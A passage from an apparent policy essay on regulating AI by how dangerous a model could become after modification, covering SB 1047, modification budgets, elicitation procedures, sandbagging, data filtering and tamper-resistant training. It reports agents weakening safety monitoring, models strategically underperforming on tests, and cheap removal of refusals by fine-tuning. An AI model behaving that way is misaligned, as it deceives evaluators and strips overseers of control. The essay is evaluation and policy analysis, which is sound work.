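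The dissenting judge in the Sixth Circuit, Richard Griffin, thought it defied common sense to call a job "ready" if it took an expert four to six hours. He preferred a Florida court's definition, based on what a reasonably skilled worker, not an expert, could do with commonly available tools. He also warned that the majority's approach had no limit, and he had a point. The federal firearms agency, ATF, admits in its handbook that the case law "is not specific", and a gun owner who guesses wrong can lose the weapon. An AI developer would be in a similar position if a court decided only after release whether a $5,000 fine-tune had been easy.

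The two 2006 cases also show how unreliable estimates of effort can be. For the same model of rifle, the government's examiner estimated 45 minutes, the expert in the Ninth Circuit case about two hours, and the expert in the Sixth Circuit case up to six. AI evaluators should expect at least as much disagreement, since they also have to guess at methods that nobody has tried yet.

The expert in the Ninth Circuit case later said that returning the rifle to its original military specification would take about five hours. The court found this irrelevant because the legal test was only whether the rifle could fire automatically. The same reasoning suits AI models. If removing a model's refusals makes it worse at answering questions about refunds, the change still counts, because an attacker doesn't need the model for that.

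Another question is whose skill to measure. In an earlier decision, the Ninth Circuit considered what the defendant knew about converting weapons, and the owner in the Sixth Circuit case was an expert gunsmith. A rule for AI has to apply to a model before anyone knows who will download it, so it needs to specify how skilled that person is assumed to be.

### California's rule for derivatives

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied this kind of thinking to AI with numerical thresholds. The version that passed the legislature covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous crimes, or something comparably grave. They couldn't have released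 a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

The same duty extended to "covered model derivatives", which made the bill an attainable-configuration rule. A derivative could be an exact copy, a copy with its safeguards removed, a copy combined with other software, or a copy fine-tuned up to a limit. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and was responsible for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, reads the bill as keeping the original developer responsible for every smaller fine-tune. On that reading, the modification budget was up to $10 million, or 50,000 times the $200 it can cost to remove a model's refusals.

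Read literally, however, the clause on fine-tuned derivatives describes copies tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" *exceeds* $10 million. That leaves out a $200 fine-tune, the change the bill's supporters had most reason to worry about. The clause would also have stopped covering any fine-tune once 3 × 10^25 operations cost less than $10 million, which Mowshowitz expected to happen by January 2027. A drafter who wants to cover cheap changes should write "does not exceed", although a court might well have looked past the wording, since the bill elsewhere told developers to test for the risks of later modification.

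The bill also addressed marginal risk. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models. A developer could therefore point to a textbook, but not to a rival's equally dangerous release. This stops two companies from each using the other's release to excuse its own, but it also restricts some models that add very little risk.

Most objections to the derivative rule concerned open weights. In Fortune (2024), the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that no developer can predict every use of its model. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that developers would stop releasing open models in response. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains why that might happen. Meta can train its Llama models to refuse dangerous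 requests but probably can't stop others from fine-tuning the refusals away, so withholding the weights might be the only way to comply.

Li's argument is strong against a rule with no limit but weaker against this bill. A developer can't foresee every use, but it can foresee that somebody will remove the model's refusals. The bill also required reasonable care, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* criticizes opponents for repeatedly describing this as a duty to guarantee that every possible use was safe. Lofgren's prediction is harder to answer. If a model without its refusals could help to cause mass casualties, the bill should lead its developer to keep the weights private. If it couldn't, the developer would still have to prepare for whatever changes a stranger might make with almost $10 million, and a cautious legal department might well decide against release.

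In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected that a law based on cost and compute would ignore smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and would give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on basic functions whenever a large system performed them. He was criticising the threshold for covering a model at all, and didn't discuss how much later modification its developer should answer for. Mozilla (2024) warned that the thresholds would quickly become obsolete and asked for a duty to update them regularly. The final bill required a state agency to revise the compute figures every year, but adjusted the dollar amounts only for inflation.

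The laws that followed dropped the idea. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts a developer's own later fine-tuning towards it, but doesn't hold the developer responsible for what outsiders do with the weights. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. Both laws rely mainly on developers publishing their safety plans and reporting incidents. A company can choose to include outsiders' modifications in its plan, but neither law specifies how large a modification it has to consider.

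Legislators also narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation, so the thresholds can go out of date, as Mozilla feared.

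### A form for the budget

A budget stated only in dollars is too vague. The gun cases suggest listing time, skill and equipment separately. An AI rule also needs to state the date and the actor's access to the model. The figures below are invented.

| | Lone user | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | One person without helpers | Ten people who sell attack tools | An intelligence agency |
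| Money | $500 | $100,000 | $50 million |
| Time | Two weeks | Six months | Two years |
| Skill | Can follow published instructions | Includes two experienced machine-learning engineers | Includes a large research team |
| Access | Public services and downloadable weights | The same, plus stolen accounts | The same, plus weights stolen from a provider |
| Date | Prices and tools on January 1, 2027 | The same | The same |

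Each column describes one actor who has all of these resources at once. The money has to cover everything the actor buys, including hired help. Otherwise, a rich amateur who could hire experts would be classed as unskilled. A test team can use the same form to describe the adversary it has to match.

With the prices and hazard limit from the earlier table, the retailer's model fails for the lone user, the criminal group and the state if its weights are public, because even the lone user can afford the dangerous fine-tune. If the model is hosted and the provider sells no fine-tuning, it fails only for the state, which might steal the weights.

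That last result shouldn't worry the retailer much. An agency with $50 million has other ways to get a model that explains how to make a toxic gas, so restricting the retailer's model would achieve little. For most commercial systems, the lone user or the criminal group is the right actor to consider. The state column is more useful for the most capable models, whose abilities even an intelligence agency would struggle to reproduce.

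The form also has to cover AI agents, since an agent with permission to edit files and run commands may be able to change its own instructions, give itself new tools or switch off a monitor. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while following routine instructions. *Senate Bill No. 1047* had already addressed part of this problem by requiring developers to explain how their tests dealt with the possibility that a model could modify models or create new ones.

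Changing a setting is free, so how far an AI agent can modify itself depends less on money and skill than on what it has permission to change and how long it runs before a person checks on it. Any set-up the agent can reach by itself should count even under a current-configuration rule, because no outsider has to act. For example, if an agent can turn off its own monitor, the examiner should test it with the monitor off.

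### Why a fixed budget reaches further each year

Modifying a model gets cheaper as computing prices fall, methods improve and people share their tools. A budget of $500 will therefore cover changes in 2030 that it doesn't cover now. If the price of a change halves every *k* months, a change that costs *C* today comes within a budget *b* after

k × log₂(C / b) months

With *k* = 9, a change that costs $50,000 today would fit a $500 budget in about five years. Nine months is how long training algorithms take to double in efficiency, according to the estimate mentioned earlier, but modification costs could fall faster or slower.

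Gun law has already faced the question of how much modification counts. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a 1968 law covering weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire applied to kits of gun parts for assembly at home. When Congress passed the law, the equipment and materials for making a reliable gun at home were too expensive for most people. By the time of the case, someone who had never seen one popular kit could build a working pistol from it in 21 minutes with common tools and online videos. Police sent about 1,600 untraceable home-built guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The court held that the 1968 wording could cover at least some of these kits, so Congress didn't need to change the word "readily" for the law to apply to products that didn't exist when it was written.

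The amount of modification a budget allows grows more slowly if the budget is set in operations rather than dollars. Cheaper chips don't change how much fine-tuning fits within 3 × 10^25 operations, but they increase how much a fixed dollar budget buys. Better methods get more out of both. If SB 1047 had become law and worked as Mowshowitz read it, halving the price of computing would have doubled the amount of fine-tuning by third parties that the original developer was responsible for.

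The money, time and skill needed to modify a model can also drop suddenly. Removing a new model's refusals may take the first person weeks, but if they publish the result, the next person only needs to download it, which takes almost no money, time or skill. A formula based on averages will not predict this drop.

Regulators should usually let the rule's reach grow rather than shrink the budget every year to keep covering the same changes. If a lone user with $500 can do more damage in 2030 than in 2027, the public faces more danger, and the rule ought to reflect it. Shrinking the budget makes sense only when people can do the same damage with other models anyway, so that restricting this one no longer prevents much.

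As costs fall, the same budget can modify a model further, which causes a problem for models that have already passed. A provider can retest a hosted model every year, but the examiner of an open-weight model has to allow in advance for the whole period in which people will use it. If that period is three years and costs halve every nine months, they will halve four times by the end. To find out what a lone user could do with $500 at the end of the third year, the examiner should test with $8,000 now.

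## Testing what a model can do after modification

Once a rule has set a modification budget, evaluators have to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model within that budget. The most direct way is to make the changes and test the result. Evaluators call this *elicitation*, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. The best score they get is only a lower bound on the model's capability, so the hard part is judging how much higher the true level might be.

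### The procedure in order

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, drafted guidelines for its field that explain most of the testing process step by step. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them.

The examiner first divides the tasks into a development set and a test set. They improve the model using the development set and keep the test set for the final score. Otherwise, they could end up tuning the model to the tasks used to score it.

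The first change is to use a version of the model without trained refusals, because a refusal doesn't show what the model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists keeping such "low-refusal" models for testing among good practices. The developer, or anyone else who holds the weights, can make this change with few resources, but an outsider testing a hosted model needs the developer's cooperation. If the step has failed, the transcripts will contain refusals. Some are easy to miss, such as a false statement that the model can't use the internet, or a half-finished task with a suggestion that somebody else complete it.

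Testers next give the model tools and a scaffold. METR's minimum is room to reason step by step, a command line whose output the model can see, and some way of handling tasks too long for the model to take in at once. Setting this up mostly takes engineers' time. A bad scaffold can make a capable model look harmless, for example if a bug cuts off the end of the instructions. Other signs of a bad scaffold are a model that doesn't use its web browser, or one that handles basic agent work worse than the previous generation did.

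The examiner then varies the prompts and lets the model try each task several times. Repeated attempts matter most when an attacker can tell which attempt worked, as with breaking into a computer. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, though five tries also cost five times as much. Very uneven scores on a single task suggest a problem, as in METR's example of an agent that gets 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. Poor elicitation could cause this, but so could ambiguous instructions or lucky guesses.

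Raising inference compute lets the model work longer on each attempt but costs more. Under-elicitation is easy to spot here because the score will still be rising when the model reaches its compute limit. The examiner should keep raising the limit until the score levels off or the cost exceeds what the attacker assumed in the modification budget could spend.

Fine-tuning on the task can be the most laborious step, since someone has to collect good solutions for the model to learn from or build a way to grade its attempts. It matters most when attackers will have the weights, which is why OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks before publishing it. If the model keeps making the same kind of mistake on the development tasks, the training hasn't worked. The score can also be too high. A model that does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks may have adapted too closely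 to the development tasks, and one that saw the test solutions in training may only be reproducing them.

Throughout this work, the examiner reads the failed attempts and sorts them by cause. METR distinguishes three:

- *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that works on nearly any task, such as a refusal or a software bug. The examiner fixes them and reruns the task, or simply counts the run as a success.
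- *Real* failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. The examiner tries to reduce them on the development set, but leaves any that appear in the final test.
- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of time, but one that checks nothing makes more mistakes. The examiner can treat these as spurious, or work on them during development and let the remaining ones stand.

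The examiner can stop when no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major cause of failure. They can also stop after dealing with the five biggest causes if new ones keep appearing. METR had not checked that failures divide into spurious and real ones. The boundary matters because an examiner who wants a low score can call a fixable failure real. METR would address this by having a third party read the transcripts.

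After the last test run, the examiner adds an *elicitation margin*, an allowance for what better elicitation might later bring out. The margin is easy to calculate, but a large one will block some models that were safe. The examiner then sets the date of the next test. Methods often improve quickly after a model's release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests adding a buffer, giving the result a limited period of validity, or both. More frequent tests cost more but leave less time for capabilities to improve unnoticed.

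Nobody can tell when a test is run whether the margin is big enough. METR would have the evaluators declare that the margin is big enough and that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Another team could then try to beat the score, and the evaluators could later compare their projection with what the model turned out to do.

### How much elicitation has added

METR tried to measure these gains in experiments published in March 2024. It assembled 195 tasks, including repairing servers, building simple web services and answering hard science questions, and ran a series of agents on them. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs. Scores had levelled off by that limit.

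The first comparison used the same simple scaffold with different versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model straight from pretraining completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, completed 30%. This 25-point gain is about as large as the one METR's best agent made when the team replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the most elaborate version, the agent proposed eight possible actions at every step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

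These results suggest that basic training in following instructions and using tools makes a large difference, and that further improvement is harder. An examiner who tests a raw model and adds 8 points to its score would badly underestimate what it can do after modification. METR also found that two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than its own simple one with the same model, so an examiner's choice of scaffold can lower the score.

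The 8 points are a weak basis for a margin today, though. METR may have understated the possible gains, because it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, without full access to the weights, and it left out many obvious techniques. Most of its tasks also weren't dangerous ones, on which OpenAI might have left more room for improvement. But METR may also have exaggerated the gains by choosing tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between these agents, and by spending only a day or two on prompts for the raw model.

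GPT-4 also came before reasoning models, which developers train to work through long problems and which benefit much more from extra inference compute. Goemans and colleagues cite two results from 2025. In one, a technique that combines many attempts at an answer let Qwen3-4B, a very small open-weight model, match OpenAI's larger o3-mini on its high setting. In the other, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Neither result gives a margin in percentage points for a dangerous task, but a test with a low compute allowance would have missed both gains.

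### One score and two verdicts

Suppose a hosted model completes 32% of a set of hacking tasks after every step of the procedure, and the rule sets a limit of 50%. These figures are invented.

| | Margin of 15 points | Margin of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 32% | 32% |
| Score with margin | 47% | 52% |
| Limit | 50% | 50% |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

The verdict changes at a margin of 18 points, and testing the model can't establish whether the right margin is above or below that. The examiner can instead look at how much the developer's earlier models improved after testing. Say the last three gained 9, 12 and 19 points in the year after their tests. Adding the average gain of about 13 points gives 45%, which is a pass, while adding the largest gain gives 51%, which is a fail. The regulator therefore has to decide whether the margin should cover a typical year or a bad one,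 and three models are very little evidence for estimating either.

Chance also affects the result. With 200 tasks, a measured score of 32% has a 95% confidence interval of about 6.5 points either way. A cautious examiner who started from the top of that range and added a 15-point margin would get 53.5% and fail the model. With 2,000 tasks, the interval shrinks to about 2 points either way, and the same calculation gives 49%. More tasks reduce this uncertainty, but they don't help the examiner choose the margin.

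A rule should state how to calculate the margin before anyone sees the score. If the developer chooses the method afterwards, it will find reasons for a low margin, such as 15 points. The rule could also link the margin to the next test date. A regulator might accept 15 points for a hosted model that must be retested in six months, since the provider can withdraw it if the score rises. For an open-weight model, the margin has to cover the whole period of use, and 20 points might well be too few.

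A fixed number of points is also crude, because a model that scores 90% can't gain 15 points, and one that scores 5% may gain far more, as GPT-4 did.

### Gains that come after the test

Even a well-chosen margin has to cover things that didn't exist when the examiner tested the model. In their June 2026 paper, Goemans and colleagues describe three kinds of *non-model gains*, their term for improvements in ability that don't come from pretraining or from the usual training after it.

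| Kind | Where it comes from | Why a test before release can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More computing work on each request | Users may spend more than the examiner did, or find better ways to spend it |
| Systems gain | Tools, scaffolds, teams of agents, fine-tuning for a narrow use | Outsiders keep inventing new set-ups |
| Asset gain | Restricted things such as classified data, government expertise or special hardware | The examiner doesn't have them |

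Attackers can combine scaffolds with compute. An agent that looks for software flaws might use a scaffold that sets out how to search and enough compute to test thousands of possible attacks. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it for espionage. Before release, Anthropic could test Claude but not a scaffold that someone else hadn't built yet.

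Asset gains, such as those from specialised data, are the hardest to estimate. Earlier research found that specialised data could improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by 1,000. But few people hold the most dangerous data, so these gains matter mainly when the budget is set for a state. A lone user is much more likely to benefit from inference and systems gains.

Goemans and colleagues also consider a future with *continual learning*, in which a model's weights keep changing as people use it. If such a model passed a test, the result would apply to weights it no longer has. Current models' weights are largely fixed, partly because training a model on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier.

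One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a scaffolded system can do. Most of the impressive demonstrations of scaffolds used models at or near the frontier, so a regulator might learn nearly everything that matters by testing the model. Goemans and colleagues accept that model tests remain necessary, but reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of capability as ordinary models improve, even if the highest level doesn't change. That is a good reply where the danger comes from the number of capable attackers, but it is weaker for the most extreme abilities, which a modest model may not reach with any scaffold.

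They propose that developers keep testing after release, watching public leaderboards, code repositories and research papers and retesting a model when someone finds a better method. They think forecasting is most promising for inference gains, which seem to follow regular trends. Systems gains are harder to predict, and for asset gains even the starting point is difficult to measure.

### When a failed attack is evidence

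An examiner's failure to make a model dangerous is useful evidence only if attackers would have failed too. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out when a developer can infer that they would. The developer tests the model with a *bounding adversary*, a team at least as capable as the attacker it fears. If the team can't get a dangerous result, the attacker probably can't either.

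In Redwood's example, the attackers are terrorists working alone and the team consists of 100 full-time contractors. The terrorists are probably fewer and less skilled than the contractors. The comparison is about labour and skill, so an evaluator can check it against the budget form described earlier. A team with two weeks and $500 can't stand in for a criminal group with six months and $100,000.

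The argument holds only if the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Over several years, outsiders will publish better scaffolds and training methods, and no company can hire a team that matches the whole machine-learning research community. A lone attacker can then download this published work instead of inventing his own methods.

For a hosted model, the developer can deal with this by repeating the test. Each time, the team can use the same published methods as the attacker, so it stays ahead of him even though it is weaker than the research community as a whole. The developer is exposed only to methods that appear between tests, and can still respond if one of them makes the model dangerous. This depends on keeping the weights secure. With an open-weight model, repeating the test would reveal the danger, but nobody could recall the copies. The first test would have to cover every method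 the research community will ever publish, which it can't do.

Anthropic has tried to build something close to a bounding adversary for jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the hundreds of participants in its *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete in October, after the company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. This is good evidence about attackers who resemble bounty hunters, though Anthropic made the comparison itself. It doesn't bound what someone could do by fine-tuning stolen weights, and a count of jailbreaks also has to account for how severe each one is.

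In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar conclusion about human attackers. They think a developer may be able to justify claiming that its elicitation was adequate, particularly if its evaluators can fine-tune a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. But if the worry is that a model will cause harm on its own, evaluators have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, because there is no human attacker whose elicitation they can aim to beat. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to show that anyone has come that close.

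They would require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review the case, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. Publishing the assumptions is an easy improvement to almost any rule. The halt is far more drastic than it sounds, because they say nobody can currently justify some of those assumptions for any model that might act autonomously.

### Models that underperform on tests

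Evaluators may test a model badly, but the model might also do worse on a test than it could. Researchers call this *sandbagging* when it is strategic. A developer could train a model to underperform so that it gets past a regulator, or the behavior could arise without anyone intending it.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues created *password-locked* models, which they trained to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, and it sometimes unlocked other hidden abilities. Recovery was less reliable without high-quality demonstrations, though reinforcement learning still often worked when the researchers could only grade the model's answers.

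METR suggests using a password-locked model to check an evaluation procedure. If evaluators can't find an ability that someone hid deliberately, they shouldn't trust their results on a model that might be hiding one on its own initiative. The comparison is imperfect because a password-locked model doesn't try to resist the training that unlocks it.

Redwood Research identifies two conditions for fine-tuning to remove underperformance. The model must underperform during training as well as in the final test, or training has nothing to correct. The training must also reward better performance, which is difficult if the model can do good work that its human graders can't recognise.

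The first condition can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose an examiner splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between a training set and a test set. If the model holds back only on colluding with other models, and that task is in the test set, fine-tuning will not train the model on it. A model might also distinguish its own text from text a human wrote for it to imitate. It could then copy the human demonstrations in training and still do badly when it has to produce its own answer.

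Sandbagging is hard to do well. If a model underperforms on only a few tasks, its low scores may look suspicious next to the others. If it underperforms on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit, because engineers are constantly trying to improve the model. These obstacles are weakest for unusual abilities, such as fooling a monitor, where nobody knows what score to expect.

When the Redwood post appeared, its author thought models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that Anthropic might be underestimating both its models' covert abilities and how often they recognise that they are being tested.

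### Reporting results with and without safeguards

An evaluator who has followed the whole procedure has two sets of results, one for the model as users get it and one for the model with its safeguards removed. Bowen and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, argue that companies should report both. The results without safeguards are an estimate of the damage that could follow if someone bypasses the safeguards or steals the weights, while the results with safeguards are evidence of whether the safeguards work.

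They illustrated the argument with the chemistry test described earlier, which also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the example, they set arbitrary limits of 60% for correct answers and 20% for compliance.

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance | Conclusion under these limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger safeguards |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | Acceptable as a hosted model if the weights stay secure |
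| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | Possibly safe even with broader access |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | Possibly safe even with broader access |

The compliance figures alone would put o1 in the same group as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only the first column shows how o1 differs from them, and the difference matters a great deal if anyone is considering publishing the weights.

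Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They also added no elicitation margin. A margin of just 6 points would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the 60% limit and change the conclusion about broader access. The table demonstrates the method well, but it is not a finding about the four models, and the researchers don't present it as one.

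A 2025 survey of company reports by Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had published results only for low-refusal versions of its models, and Google only for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. Bowen and colleagues want companies, at a minimum, to disclose whether a model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance and to give government institutes secure access to the version without safeguards. Publishing a full set of scores would let outsiders check the company's reasoning, but it could show attackers which models are worth stealing.

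### What the EU and the companies require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, sets detailed duties on elicitation for the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with part of the AI Act. Companies that sign it must use at least state-of-the-art methods to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. They must test the model with scaffolds and tools like those its users will have. Their evaluators must also match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, a requirement close to Redwood's bounding adversary.

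The Code also says evaluators should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs and refusals that lower the score. It says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. That is plenty of time to match what a lone user could do in two weeks, but a criminal group might have six months.

The Code requires companies to apply a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, later improvements and the accuracy of similar past assessments, but it doesn't specify how large the margin must be. In their report to the EU's AI Office, companies must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when fully elicited, which is much of what Bowen and colleagues asked for.

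A company has to update that report when it has good grounds to think its case for safety no longer holds, for example because of new tools, more inference compute or better evaluation methods. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, but it can skip this if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources haven't changed. A company might claim that exemption for a model it hasn't modified, even if outsiders have found better ways to use it. The general duty to update should still apply if the company learns of those better uses.

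The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies more on regular disclosure. The company promises a risk report every three to six months, with capability test results for all its publicly released models and some internal ones, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The main text doesn't prescribe an elicitation procedure, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its May 2025 policy had a separate chapter on capability assessment, with a preliminary stage, a comprehensive stage and a decision. The newer approach is more flexible, but it gives outsiders fewer commitments to hold the company to before a report comes out.

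OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie decisions to capability tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers use the tests in much the same way under each company's framework, to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities that the company named in advance. OpenAI's April 2025 version called for testing a model that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolds, and for fine-tuning it if the company planned to release the weights. OpenAI treated the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework was less specific, and said the company aimed to give models "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" during tests.

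Outsiders can partly check what companies do in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reporting of eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the Code's requirements. It looks for evidence such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in tests on biological and chemical weapons. These details let a reader judge how hard the evaluators tried, but not how large the margin should be. A company that signed the Code could choose a margin of 15 or 20 points for the model that scored 32%, as long as it could justify its choice to the AI Office.

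## Making dangerous modification harder

If a model fails an attainable-configuration rule, its developer can keep the weights private or try to make the dangerous versions harder to reach. In the earlier notation, the second option means removing changes from *M(a, b)* or making them cost more than the budget. Refusal training doesn't achieve this for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals for $200 or less.

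A developer's other options depend on who controls the weights. The developer of an open-weight model has to build every defence into the weights before release, while one that hosts its model can also control the fine-tuning.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

The most durable method so far is to keep a model from learning dangerous material. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to know nothing about a set of biology topics that researchers use as a fairly harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge.

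The team drew up a list of technical terms from documents on those topics. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage of training, a milder version added a small classifier to review the flagged documents and keep the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

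The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder of two tests of the unwanted knowledge, and they showed no overall loss in subjects other than biology. The team then trained them further on the kind of material that had been filtered out. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Defences added after a model's original training had withstood less than a tenth as much.

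One of those other defences was *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model so that dangerous topics scramble its internal processing. It worked about as well as filtering as long as nobody changed the weights. But further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid it, so a user could remove it by accident. The same training did not give the filtered models the dangerous knowledge they lacked.

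Each attack of ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but argue that the training data may be the main obstacle. The stand-in dataset and others like it, along with their test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. The researchers think collecting good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, but they say nobody understands well how much effort an effective dataset takes. The case for filtering as a barrier therefore depends heavily on a guess about the price of data, which would fall sharply if someone published a suitable dataset.

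Filtering also did not stop models from using dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. In a test of 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no model withstood further training combined with text supplied in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text could simply read it, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single fact in an abstract, but less so for work that requires finding and combining many papers. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject does worse at such work than one that has it, when both can search the web. Until that is tested, an examiner should test a filtered model with a search tool before passing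 it. The provider of a hosted model could even use retrieval to its advantage, by keeping sensitive biology in a separate database and connecting it only for customers it trusts.

Whether the results carry over to the largest models is uncertain. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) offers some encouragement, because filtering both individual tokens and whole documents worked better as the models grew. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that filtering tokens removed less of the useful text than filtering documents. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was only about 1/30.

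Casper and colleagues, however, cite a study in which filtering proved ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

Filtering seems to work for knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable part of the training data, such as a branch of biology, but it works poorly for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise facts. Hacking is a difficult case because much of the knowledge needed to attack computers is also needed to defend them.

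### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. *Unlearning* methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports successful attacks on every unlearning method in its tests, and fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring the knowledge.

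*Tamper-resistant training* tries to prevent this by rehearsing the attack. The best-known version is TAR, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It works as follows:

1. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard.
2. They simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model to remove it.
3. They measure how badly the safeguard has failed in the altered version.
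4. They adjust the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage, while keeping the model good at ordinary tasks.
5. They repeat this many times with different simulated attacks.

The training tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

α × (failure of the safeguard after a simulated attack, on average) + β × (loss of ordinary ability)

The developer chooses α and β. The second term is necessary because a model full of random numbers would resist every attack but be useless. Some related defences train the model so that a successful attack also makes its general abilities collapse.

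Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in tests with up to 26 different attacks. Independent tests have been much less favourable. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, using the models their developers had released. They repeated nearly the same attacks five times, with the training examples in a different random order each time, and both defences failed in some runs. Attackers can keep whichever run works, so a defence needs to hold in every run.

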